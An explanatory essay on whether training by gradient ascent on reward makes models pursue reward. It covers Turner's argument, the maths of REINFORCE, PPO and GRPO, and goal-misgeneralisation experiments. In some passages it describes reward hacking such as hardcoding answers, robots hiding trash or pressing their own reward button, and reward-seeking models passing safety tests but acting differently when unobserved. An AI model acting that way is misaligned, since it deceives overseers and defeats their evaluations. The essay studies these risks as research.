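# Does training by gradient ascent on reward produce models that pursue reward?

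## The question and the terms it uses

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, a person or program scores its behaviour with a number called reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Researchers first used the method mainly for games and robots, and AI companies now also use it to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Textbooks commonly describe it as learning to maximise reward. Many people infer that a system trained this way wants reward, or would come to want it if training went on long enough. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from acting against their builders' intentions, disagree about whether that follows.

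Much of the argument goes back to Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), in which Turner argued that reward is in general not what the trained system tries to obtain. In the comments, a reader agreed but could not reconcile the argument with an intuition about machine learning. Gradient ascent, the usual training procedure, moves a model towards settings that earn high reward. The reader wrote that it may not reach a maximum, but it is an attempt to get to one, and "in that sense the model does optimize for reward." The reader asked whether this was special to gradient ascent and whether it made models trained that way more dangerous, or whether Turner was only pointing out that training can stop at a local maximum, a setting that no small change improves, and miss the best setting.

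Turner accepted the premise but rejected the conclusion. He replied that in the simplest methods of this kind, each update increases the probability of actions that seem to have produced reward. He expected the process to find policies with very high reward, "but that doesn't mean the model is optimizing for reward." His objection therefore does not depend on training failing to maximize reward. He did not address the question about danger in his reply.

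### A robot that puts away trash

An example from Turner's essay can illustrate all the basic terms. A person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts a piece of trash in the bin.

Suppose a neural network controls the robot. The network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which researchers write collectively as θ. It takes in a camera image and outputs a probability for each action, perhaps 0.6 for grabbing the can on the floor, 0.3 for driving past it and 0.1 for standing still. The policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. The parameters fix the policy completely, so training can change what the robot does only by changing the parameters. The term "policy" applies however the network arrives at its probabilities, whether it is a bundle of reflexes or a system that reasons at length about consequences.

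Reward is the number that the training process assigns to what the robot did, here 1 for each press of the button and 0 otherwise. The grader is whoever or whatever assigns that number. In this example it is a person; for a language model it is often a program that runs tests on the model's code, or a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. The reward usually goes to the training algorithm and need not appear on the robot's camera. This is easy to miss because, in everyday use, a reward is normally something the recipient gets and enjoys. Turner proposed the term "cognition-updater" instead, to describe only the effect on the network without suggesting pleasure.

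One run of the robot through a room, from start to finish, is an episode. Adding up the rewards in an episode gives its return. Because the rooms differ and the policy deals in probabilities, the return varies from one episode to the next, and what training tries to raise is the average, the expected return:

J(θ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here r₁ to r_T are the rewards at each step of an episode, and E is the average over episodes that the policy with parameters θ produces on the training tasks. The training distribution is the range of situations the robot meets in training. If the robot trains only in kitchens and offices, its behavior in a warehouse does not affect J(θ).

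A toy version with a single parameter shows how the pieces fit. Each episode contains one can and one decision, and the robot bins the can with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A binned can brings a reward of 1, so the expected return is simply p. At θ = 0 the robot bins half the cans and J(θ) is 0.5. At θ = 2 it bins about 88 per cent of them and J(θ) is about 0.88. Gradient ascent finds the small change in the parameters that raises J(θ) fastest, makes that change, and repeats; with one parameter it just keeps pushing θ upwards. A real network may have billions of parameters, and the algorithm has to estimate the best direction from sampled episodes, but the principle is the same. (Programmers often write the same procedure as gradient *descent* on the negative of the return, which is why both names turn up in these debates.)

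In the toy version, reward appears in the definition of J(θ) and in the procedure that changes θ, but not in the policy. When the robot with θ = 2 meets a can, it computes a probability from θ and acts on it, and nothing in that computation represents the button, the person or the reward. The robot earns nearly nine tenths of the available reward but has no way to want it, so high reward does not entail pursuit of reward. The example does not show whether a network large enough to contain a model of its own training would pursue reward.

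### Three claims behind one phrase

"The model optimises for reward" can mean at least three things, and the reader's comment passes from one to another.

It can mean that *training optimises the model by reward*. This describes the algorithm, and it is true of the trash robot from its first day, before it has learned to avoid the furniture.

"Pursuing reward" can mean that *the model's behaviour earns a lot of reward*. If a person rewards a trash-collecting robot by pressing a button, anyone can check this by counting the presses. Training on reward is neither necessary nor sufficient for pursuing reward in this sense. A robot that follows hand-written instructions for finding and binning trash would earn plenty of presses without any such training, and a training run with badly chosen settings can leave a robot as useless as it was at the start.

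Or it can mean that *the model chooses actions in order to get reward*. In this sense, the robot drives towards the can because it expects that binning the can will bring a press, and it would do something else if it expected that to bring a press instead. "Pursuing reward" is a general name for this. A robot that pursues reward may still get a low return, because it may be wrong about what earns presses. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) notes that current language models sometimes misjudge whether a grader is present or what it rewards.

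Turner accepted the reader's premise, which concerns the algorithm and the return, but denied the claim about the model's reasons for acting. In the same comments, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, suggested terms that would have prevented some of the confusion. He distinguishes the optimisation target of the learning algorithm from that of the policy, and avoids "the agent's target" because it could mean either. He disliked the essay's title because it implies that there is only one target. He predicted that most reinforcement learning researchers would give broadly sensible answers if the two were kept separate.

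Turner was less charitable to the field. He collected sentences from textbooks and surveys, including the statement that the agent's job is to find a policy that maximises some long-run measure of reinforcement, and took them as signs of a widespread false belief. Daniel Filan replied that the sentences are correct as written, because finding such a policy is the job in the sense that researchers would replace a training algorithm that did not do it. Filan has a point about that sentence. In much of the textbook literature, "agent" covers both the learner and its learning algorithm, whereas Turner's essay is about what the trained network does after training. A reader who applies the textbook sentence to the trained network unknowingly changes what "agent" refers to.

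Turner defended two claims that need different support. The first is that we can't conclude that a trained model pursues reward just because training selects for reward. The second is a prediction that models trained by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. Turner acknowledged that reward *can* be an agent's target, and he expected it to be a weaker, secondary value in generally intelligent systems. He later added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from sampled rewards without planning through a learned model of the world.

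Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputed the forecast. He argued that if a system understands the world well, selecting the actions it expects to bring reward will tend to score better than trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour it. This argument is about which policies score best, and it can be right even if the inference from selection alone is invalid. In his review of the essay, Olli Järviniemi praised Turner for refuting the idea that reward is the target by definition. He later clarified that reward-seeking behaviour is "totally compatible with the point of the post", and that he considers various forms of it very likely.

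### Two definitions of pursuing reward

Järviniemi also complained, fairly, that maximising reward is not well defined, because a model could be maximising several different things. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward on the current episode. It distinguishes this from an AI that wants strong reinforcement of each individual action, and from one that wants developers to deploy it, whatever its reward. Two definitions matter most for the dispute about gradient ascent, and they apply to different models.

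Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and, when it has to choose, reliably takes reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. In his example, the choice is between the brain's reward signal without the pizza and the pizza without the signal. For the robot, the choice is between a button press with the trash still on the floor and a clean floor with no press. The definition concerns only choices, and Turner says explicitly that a reward optimizer need not represent reward internally or search for it.

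Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it has some internal representation of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. A model without such a representation is not reward-seeking. The degree of reward-seeking can vary with the setting. For example, a language model might rely on simple habits for pleasing users in ordinary conversation but reason explicitly about graders when a programming task resembles its training. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use. The model may seek the grader's approval as an end in itself or only as a means, for instance to keep developers from modifying it.

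A robot can be a reward optimizer without being reward-seeking. Suppose the button hung on the wall during training, the robot sometimes knocked against it, and every knock counted as a press. Training would then strengthen whatever movements led to the knocks, and the robot could end up with a reflex to push any red disc in view at arm's height. Given a choice between a live button and a can that earns no reward, it goes for the button every time and collects a lot of reward, so it passes Turner's test. But it is not reward-seeking, because it has no notion of a grader and would push a painted disc with no wire behind it just as readily.

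An agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle and crash into targets that gave points, and it never finished the race. Højmark and colleagues don't count this as reward-seeking because the agent could score highly without any awareness of being scored. It is harder to tell whether the agent is a reward optimizer. It took points over finishing, which looks like the choice that Turner describes, but the behaviour fits equally well with pursuing the targets themselves. A test to distinguish the two would have to offer points and targets separately.

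The reverse case needs a more sophisticated robot, one that cares about clean floors and understands that the person retrains robots that score badly. During training it studies what the person likes to see and does that, even where it would clean differently if left alone. Once training has ended for good and reward no longer affects its future, it prefers a clean floor without a press to a press without a clean floor. This robot is reward-seeking in the sense of Højmark and colleagues, because its behaviour during training depends on its beliefs about the grader, but it is not a reward optimizer, because it does not reliably prefer reward to the task.

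Showing that a model is a reward optimizer takes different evidence from showing reward-seeking. A single choice of reward over the task can be evidence that a model is a reward optimizer, though only repeated choices show that the preference is reliable. To show reward-seeking, an experimenter has to find out whether the choice would change if the model believed something different about its grader.

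### Where the claims predict different behaviour

In the training rooms, the person sees everything and presses the button exactly when trash lands in the bin. A robot that aims at a clean floor and a robot that aims at button presses therefore do the same things and earn the same return. Højmark and colleagues make the corresponding point that a language model that follows the grader and one that follows the developer behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends.

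The two robots can behave differently when reward no longer matches the task. Suppose the room has a rug and the person judges the result from the doorway. A robot that pursues button presses, and understands how the person judges, has a reason to sweep the trash under the rug if that is quicker, while a robot that aims to get trash into the bin does not. If the person goes home for the night and both robots know that nobody will assign any reward until morning, only the cleaning robot still has a reason to work. If the button is within reach, the reward-pursuing robot has a reason to press it itself. An observer who knows only that reward shaped both robots, and that both earned a high return in training, cannot tell which behaviour to expect in any of these cases.

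A mistake in either direction can lead developers astray. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may do well on safety tests because it recognises what the tests reward, and then behave differently where oversight is missing or flawed. Developers who wrongly rule out reward pursuit will therefore trust those scores too much. If they wrongly assume it, they may put all their effort into guarding the button and devising a reward that would be safe to maximise, while the robot's behaviour in new situations depends on something else it learned in training. Turner thought the field was making this second mistake, and he urged researchers to ask what kinds of thinking a given pattern of reward builds into a network.

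## How reward enters a gradient update

Whether training makes a network pursue reward depends partly on how the algorithm uses the reward. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) described the simplest algorithm that follows the gradient of expected return, REINFORCE. Developers now train language models with methods that build on REINFORCE's formula.

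### From expected return to an update

Write τ for the full record of one episode, meaning every situation s₁, s₂, … and every action a₁, a₂, … in it. R(τ) is the return of that episode, and P(τ|θ) is the probability that a policy with parameters θ produces it. The expected return is then a weighted sum over all possible episodes:

J(θ) = Σ P(τ|θ) R(τ)

The gradient of J(θ), written ∇J(θ), is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. Changing the parameters makes some episodes more likely and others less likely. It does not change the return of any particular episode, because the grader would score the same record the same way whatever parameters produced it. Only the probabilities have a slope:

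∇J(θ) = Σ ∇P(τ|θ) R(τ)

Nobody can list every possible episode, so the algorithm needs something it can estimate from a sample. The slope of log x is 1/x, which means that ∇P equals P times ∇log P. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over the episodes that the policy actually produces:

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) ∇log P(τ|θ)]

The probability of an episode is a long product. It contains the probability of the starting situation, the probability that the policy gave to each action, and the probability that the world then moved to each next situation. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The parameters affect only the policy's terms, so the slopes of all the others are zero. If π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, what remains is:

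∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) × (∇log π(a₁|s₁) + … + ∇log π(a_T|s_T))]

To use this formula, the algorithm runs a batch of episodes, computes the expression in square brackets for each one, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction of the average. Williams proved that if all parameters share one step size, the average update is proportional to the gradient of expected reward.

Moving the parameters a small step in the direction of each term ∇log π(a|s) makes action a more probable in situation s. The return multiplies this term, so a large return produces a large move, a return of zero produces no move, and a negative return produces a move in the opposite direction. The algorithm never differentiates the return, so it needs no information about how the grader arrived at the number, and the grader can be a person or a program.

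The sample code in OpenAI's *Part 3*, the chapter on policy optimisation in its Spinning Up course, also keeps reward separate from the policy network, which takes only an observation as input. Another function, which runs only during training, takes the observations, actions and returns (which the code calls "weights") and multiplies the log-probability of each action by its weight. Deleting the returns after training would not change how the policy runs. Some other designs give the network reward as an input, but REINFORCE does not.

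In the plain formula, every action in an episode gets the same weight, including actions that didn't affect the reward. If the trash robot puts a can in the bin and then drives into a wall, the button press strengthens both actions. Over many episodes the error averages out, because the robot hits walls in bad episodes too. OpenAI recommends weighting each action only by the rewards that come after it, which reduces the noise without changing the average update.

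### Two actions and one parameter

We can apply the formula to the one-parameter trash robot. Action A, binning the can, earns 1, and action B, leaving it, earns 0. The robot picks A with probability p = σ(θ), where σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so J(θ) = p as before. The slope of log p with respect to θ is 1 − p, and the slope of log(1 − p) is −p.

At θ = 0 the policy picks each action half the time. When it picks A, the update is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. When it picks B, the update is 0 × (−0.5) = 0. The average is 0.25, which is the true slope of J(θ) at that point. One step along this average with a learning rate of 1 moves θ to 0.25 and raises the probability of A from 0.50 to about 0.56. A second step raises it to about 0.62. With enough steps the probability approaches 1, and the policy earns nearly all the available reward.

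All that the updates leave behind is a larger θ, which does not record that A earned 1, or that anyone was scoring.

Now add 10 to both rewards, so that A earns 11 and B earns 10. The average update is still 0.25:

| Rewards for A and B | Subtracted first | Update after A | Update after B | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 11 and 10 | nothing | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 |
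| 11 and 10 | 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The extra 10 cancels because the probabilities must add up to 1, so whatever raises one action lowers the other. A person would care a great deal about ten free units of something they wanted, but here the average update depends only on how much better one action did than the other. (Adding a constant to every *step* is different if the policy can affect how long an episode lasts, because longer episodes then earn more.)

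Individual updates do change drastically. If the policy picks B first, a single step of size 1 takes θ to −5 and the probability of A to under 1 per cent, so the policy will rarely pick A after that. Williams reports a milder form of this in a closely related algorithm for two actions. Its average update always favours the better action, but it is certain to settle on one action and has some chance of settling on the worse one.

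### What the chisel leaves behind

A real network has many parameters, and an update changes them by different amounts. The algorithm works backwards through the calculation that produced the action, and in plain gradient ascent the parameters that most influenced the action's probability change the most. Suppose that one part of the trash robot's network responds to cans near the centre of the image and another part moves the arm. When the person presses the button after a successful grab, the update may strengthen the connection between the two, and that change remains after the person leaves. In Turner's words, reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into the agent.

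The main text of Turner's essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. Read strictly, this would mean that a network with no thoughts about reward could never acquire any. One commenter asked how gradient descent could then produce a language model that considers the meanings of words, since an untrained network does not. Turner pointed to a footnote acknowledging that training produces image classifiers from random numbers. In November 2022 he corrected the main text as well, writing that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations and does not only strengthen existing computations. He still holds that updates are local and build on what the network has. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily come to run from large furry animals in general.

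The correction undermines a simple argument for Turner's conclusion. A robot early in training may have no thoughts about the button, but that does not show that training cannot create them. Turner's better argument is that the rewarded actions require some computations and not others. A network that turns right when the maze exit is on the right, but not when a wall is there, has to distinguish exits from walls, but does not have to compute the contents of the memory location where the training program stores the reward. Turner offered this as a reason to expect the first kind of computation to develop before the second, which is plausible for a network that starts with random weights and learns a narrow task. It is much less convincing for a language model, which has been trained on text about tests, ratings and reinforcement learning before it is ever rewarded. Turner conceded in a 2025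 note that he had not understood this in 2022, and that training on human ratings may well reinforce thoughts about reward.

Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) restates part of Turner's argument in simpler terms. Ringer used to think of reinforcement learning as giving a dog a biscuit when it sits, so that the dog learns to sit for biscuits. Ringer now thinks it is more like asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the ones that don't. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, even though no dog has ever had a biscuit. Ringer also imagines training from the model's side, as waking with no memories, acting, falling unconscious, and waking again slightly altered, without ever receiving anything.

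This is accurate for REINFORCE, although the breeding comparison leaves out that a breeder waits for chance variation, whereas the gradient gives a direction of improvement. But Ringer also claims it "should be obvious" that a model will not learn the goal of getting more reward, and this does not follow from the model not seeing the reward. People work for a reputation after their death, which they will never observe, and a model that has learned what reward is from text could aim at it without receiving it as an input. Ringer does allow that training would favour a model with an internal goal closely correlated with reward. A commenter on the post objected that this depends on which models are nearby in parameter space, because there may be no path to a high-reward model that has only low-reward neighbours.

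### Baselines and critics

Developers rarely use REINFORCE in its plain form because its updates are noisy. The standard remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to subtract a number called a baseline from the reward before multiplying. Here the baseline is 10.5, the policy's average reward, and the update is exactly 0.25 whichever action the policy picks. A baseline can be any number that does not depend on the action taken, and subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged for the same reason that adding 10 did.

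A single baseline works badly in a task with many situations, because a robot next to a can tends to get more presses than a robot in an empty corridor. Developers therefore commonly train a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each situation, adjusting it to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the returns that follow. An action's advantage is its expected return minus the policy's average return from that situation. The update multiplies by an estimate of this advantage instead of the raw return. If the critic predicts 0.9 when a can is within reach, binning the can (a return of 1) gives an estimated advantage of 0.1, and dropping it (a return of 0) gives −0.9.

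The critic represents expected reward, but in the standard arrangement the policy does not use it to choose actions, and developers can discard it after training. In some programs the policy and the critic share layers, so the network that chooses actions also contains features useful for predicting return. This makes it harder to claim that nothing in the model represents reward than it was for the model with one parameter. But the shared features may only help the policy recognise cans, so they do not show that it chooses actions by their predicted return.

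### Methods used on language models

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its probability when the policy took it, and let Â be its estimated advantage. PPO takes many small steps to raise the average of

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â)

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the policy took an action with probability 0.50. If the advantage was positive, raising the probability beyond 0.60 brings no further gain in this formula. If it was negative, there is no further gain from going below 0.40. The minimum ensures that the clipping does not hide a move in the wrong direction: if a good action has become less likely, the formula still favours raising it again.

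PPO's formula is a substitute for the expected return, J(θ). OpenAI says that calling PPO a policy gradient algorithm is "slightly inaccurate". It also warns that even in plain policy gradient code, the gradient of the loss matches that of expected return only at the current parameters and on data those parameters produced. After one step on a batch, the loss on that batch no longer tracks expected return, and continuing to minimise it will usually make the policy worse.

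A critic for a language model takes a lot of memory and computation because it is usually as large as the model being trained, according to *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025). Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, doesn't use a critic. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, the grader scores them, and the group's average score serves as the baseline. GRPO subtracts this baseline from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores to get the answer's advantage. If one answer out of eight is right, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the seven wrong ones get about −0.4 each. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.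 The formula also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, so GRPO does not optimise reward alone.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives very hard and very easy questions more influence than they would have under the plain gradient, an effect that *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls difficulty bias. When four of a group's eight answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the advantages. When only one is right, dividing roughly triples them. GRPO also introduces a bias by averaging over the length of each answer, so that a long wrong answer receives less penalty per word than a short one. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, warn that this may make wrong answers progressively longer, and they propose a version called Dr. GRPO that removes both biases.

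If the argument for Dr. GRPO is right, rambling can increase in training without earning reward. An observer who assumed that the model does whatever is rewarded would look for a reward that isn't there. It is less clear how much the biases matter in practice. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on agents that search for information and found no clear gain in performance from Dr. GRPO. It also points out that both methods learn from answers written by a slightly outdated policy, and that the clipping used to handle this introduces its own bias.

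### Q-learning

Q-learning does not climb the expected return at all. A network estimates, for each action in each situation, the total future reward that would follow, and the program usually picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step, training moves the estimate for the action taken towards a target:

target = r + γ × (highest estimate in the next situation)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. According to OpenAI's *Part 2*, another chapter of the same course, such methods optimise performance "only indirectly", by training the estimates to agree with one another and with the rewards.

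In the two-action example, a Q-learner's estimates approach 1 for A and 0 for B. If 10 is added to both rewards, they approach 11 and 10. Adding 10 did not change the average policy gradient update, but the Q-learner stores the amount of reward in its estimates and picks A because its estimate is higher. This is much closer to choosing an action because of the reward it will bring, so the argument from the one-parameter policy does not apply here.

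Still, a Q-learner's value estimates depend on its training and can be wrong. A robot trained where every red disc was a working button may assign a high value to a painted disc. Random errors can also mislead it. *Q-Learning and Value-Based RL*, a set of Stanford course notes, explains that the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. A Q-learner also doesn't need any concept of a grader, so it need not be reward-seeking in the sense of Højmark and colleagues.

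### Where practice departs from the gradient

The reader who questioned Turner described gradient ascent as an attempt to reach a maximum of reward. That description is only roughly true of many practical algorithms, but Turner's objection does not depend on the inaccuracy.

One discrepancy comes from the discount factor, γ. The gradient of discounted return uses γ both to shrink later rewards and to shrink the updates for later actions, but most programs leave out the second use. Nota and Thomas (2019) showed in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function.

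Their counterexample has two decisions. Say that the robot must first pick up a can, with probability σ(θ₁), and then bin it, with probability σ(θ₂), and earns 1 only if it does both. Writing σ′ for the slope of σ, the usual update moves the two parameters in proportion to

γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂) and σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)

If these were the slopes of a single smooth surface, the θ₁ slope would change with θ₂ at the same rate as the θ₂ slope changes with θ₁. The rates are γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), which differ whenever γ is below 1, so the updates are not the gradient of any smooth function. This does no harm here, because both updates are positive and the robot learns to do both things anyway.

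In another example from Nota and Thomas, the usual update does a great deal of harm. A single parameter sets the probability p of choosing A over B at two successive decisions. At the first, A earns 1 and B loses 1. At the second, A loses 2 but leads to a reward of 100, while B earns 2 but leads to a loss of 100. They set γ to 0, so only immediate rewards count. The correct gradient of discounted return then depends only on the first decision and favours A. The usual update gives both decisions equal weight, adding 2p(1 − p) for the first and subtracting 4p(1 − p) for the second, so it pushes the policy towards always choosing B. That policy has the lowest possible return both with discounting (−1) and without it (−99). Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and say that similar cases exist at 0.99 or higher when episodes are long.

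Nota and Thomas reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that all eight omitted the factor, while only one of the eight corresponding papers acknowledged the omission. Three years later, *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) still described the shortened formula as often mistaken by researchers for the true gradient. Nota and Thomas set out the limits of their result more carefully in a revision of October 2026. Omitting the factor changes nothing when γ is 1 or an episode has a single step, so the result does not apply to language-model training that scores a complete answer without discounting. Omitting it also works well in many applications, for reasons that remain unclear.

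Noise also makes the estimated gradient differ from the true one. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) studied PPO and a related method, TRPO, on simulated walking robots. It compared gradient estimates from about 2,000 situation-action pairs, the usual number at the time, with an estimate of the true gradient from ten million. The directions agreed poorly and were sometimes uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Agreement got worse as training went on and was worse on harder tasks. The critics were also inaccurate. On one task their predictions were off by about 50 per cent, but agents trained without a baseline received almost ten times less reward.

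Ilyas and colleagues also checked whether steps that improved the substitute objective improved the reward. Early in training they generally did. Later they often lowered it, and for PPO this happened even when the researchers used far more samples than usual. The agents nevertheless kept earning more reward as training continued. These experiments, from 2018, used small networks on robot simulations, so they are weak evidence about how accurate the updates are for a large language model today.

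## Why high reward does not reveal the goal

The usual case for thinking that a trained model must want reward has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Gradient ascent selects for parameters that earn high reward.
2. This model came out of gradient ascent and earns high reward.
3. So this model pursues reward.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. The argument also needs the premise that only a policy that pursues reward can earn a lot of it, and the trash robot with one parameter is a counterexample to that. But that robot is too simple to pursue anything. A defender could reply that a more capable model has to aim at something, and that the obvious candidate is what training selected for.

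Turner answered that training never selects for reward alone. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in every training room. Any update that makes reward more likely then also makes the agent more likely to reach the goal and to reach a red object. Training selects for whatever always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward, so this selection is no reason to single out reward as the agent's aim.

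This is strictly true only of things that always accompany reward. If the goal is red in 98 of 100 rooms, but in the other two it is blue and another object is red, an agent that heads for red objects loses reward in those two rooms, so the gradient favours an agent that doesn't. Only experiments can show how much a few exceptions matter in practice.

### Three policies with the same return

An agent could be trained on a video game level that runs from left to right, with a coin at the right-hand end. Touching the coin ends the episode and adds 1 to a counter, which the training algorithm uses as the reward. One policy heads for the coin, a second runs to the right, and a third does whatever it expects to raise the counter. In training, touching the coin is the only way to raise the counter, so all three run right, jump over the obstacles and touch the coin.

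The table adds two situations that never occurred in training. In one, the coin is on a ledge halfway along. In the other, the coin is in its usual place, but a switch to the left of the start adds 5 to the counter and ends the episode. The counter-raising policy has correct information about what the switch does.

| Policy | Training | Coin on the ledge | Switch within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Touches the coin, earns 1 | Climbs to the coin, earns 1 | Touches the coin, earns 1 |
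| Go right | Touches the coin, earns 1 | Runs past the coin, earns 0 | Touches the coin, earns 1 |
| Raise the reward counter | Touches the coin, earns 1 | Climbs to the coin, earns 1 | Presses the switch, earns 5 |

Moving the coin shows whether the agent has only learned to go right, but not whether its goal is to reach the coin or to raise the reward counter. A developer who moved the coin and watched the agent fetch it might conclude that training had worked as intended, even if the agent would leave the coin for the switch as soon as it could.

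Two parameter settings that give the same action probabilities in every training situation have the same expected return, even if they lead to different actions elsewhere. Policies with many different goals can therefore all have a return of 1. Training affects what a network does in new situations, because the same parameters operate there, but the reward does not determine what that behavior will be. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) attributes the outcome partly to chance, such as the random starting parameters, and partly to inductive biases, which are the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to find some solutions more easily than others.

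Shah and colleagues also give an example small enough to calculate the whole set. It does not involve reinforcement learning. An assistant learns to book flights by finding a rule that reproduces a user's past choices. It rates each flight as

w₁ × cost + w₂ × stops + w₃ × night

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 for a day flight, and it books the flight with the highest rating. The user, Alice, has twice chosen the only non-stop flight out of three. Working through the costs in the example, the assistant rates her choices at least as highly as the alternatives whenever

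w₂ ≤ 3w₁, w₂ ≤ w₃ − w₁ and w₂ ≤ w₃ + w₁

Each condition puts a ceiling on w₂, the weight on stops. If w₂ is low enough, the other two weights can be positive or negative. Alice prefers cheap, non-stop, daytime flights. The weights (−1, −5, −3) express those preferences and meet all three conditions. So do the weights (1, −5, 2), which favour expensive night flights. An assistant with those weights gets every training example right, but on Shah and colleagues' test list it books the flight that Alice would like least.

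### Agents that ran past the coin

The game in the table simplifies a real experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. This happens when an agent still acts competently in an unfamiliar environment but appears to pursue something other than the training reward, and so earns little of it.

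Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent saw only the screen. It trained with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps and learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random reachable places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

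An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often, so its score means little without a comparison. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper that repeated the training, the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, because the agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right, past it. Shah and colleagues tested ten separately trained agents with the coin made invisible. The agents' average reward hardly changed, which suggests that they had been hitting the coin by accident.

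Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made agents much more likely to go for the coin, and that more randomisation helped further. Varying the training levels had less effect in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a small area near the top right corner, the agent still used the corner as a guide, although this reduced its reward. It stopped doing so only when the area was quite large.

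In another of their games, the agent learned to value a means to reward. It had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so picking up every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though it could use only half the keys. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn such substitutes because they are simpler or come up more often than the real objective.

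An experiment by Langosco and colleagues counts against the idea that the CoinRun agent wants reward and mistakenly expects to find it at the end of the level. The agent could not have discovered such a mistake, because its network has no memory and doesn't receive the reward as an input. Its policy shared most of its layers with the critic, the network that predicts return. The critic gave its highest predictions at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the agent had been heading for the place where its network predicted the most reward, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right.

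### An agent that could see its reward

One case that Shah and colleagues describe answers the same objection more directly, because the agent observed its past reward. The agent moved through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and five coloured spheres. It gained reward for visiting the spheres in the right order and lost reward for visiting a wrong one, and the order changed in every episode. In training, a scripted bot that knew the order sometimes accompanied the agent. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot disappeared.

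For the test, the researchers replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent could have noticed that its reward was falling, stopped following the bot and worked out the order for itself. Instead it kept following the bot and collecting penalties, and did far worse than an agent that moves at random. It was still good at getting past obstacles and tracking the bot. The reward was also correct, since the agent had only ever earned it for visiting the right spheres.

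It is hard to describe this agent as pursuing reward. It had a memory and evidence that its behaviour was losing reward, but it kept following its partner. Its training also included a separate exercise in predicting the partner's position, which may have made the partner unusually prominent in what the network learned. Reward alone might not have produced an agent that followed its partner so persistently. Shah and colleagues found this failure in an agent that another team had built for a different purpose.

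When they say that an agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal, they mean only that an observer can view the behaviour as carrying out some task well. They don't claim that the agent represents the goal or desires it. "Go right" might be a plan or a set of reflexes, and the argument against the selection inference works either way.

### Language models with the same reward

These agents learned a single game from scratch, whereas language models begin reinforcement learning already knowing a great deal, including how to cheat on tests. When a model earns reward through an unintended solution, such as hardcoding the expected answers, researchers call it specification gaming, or reward hacking.

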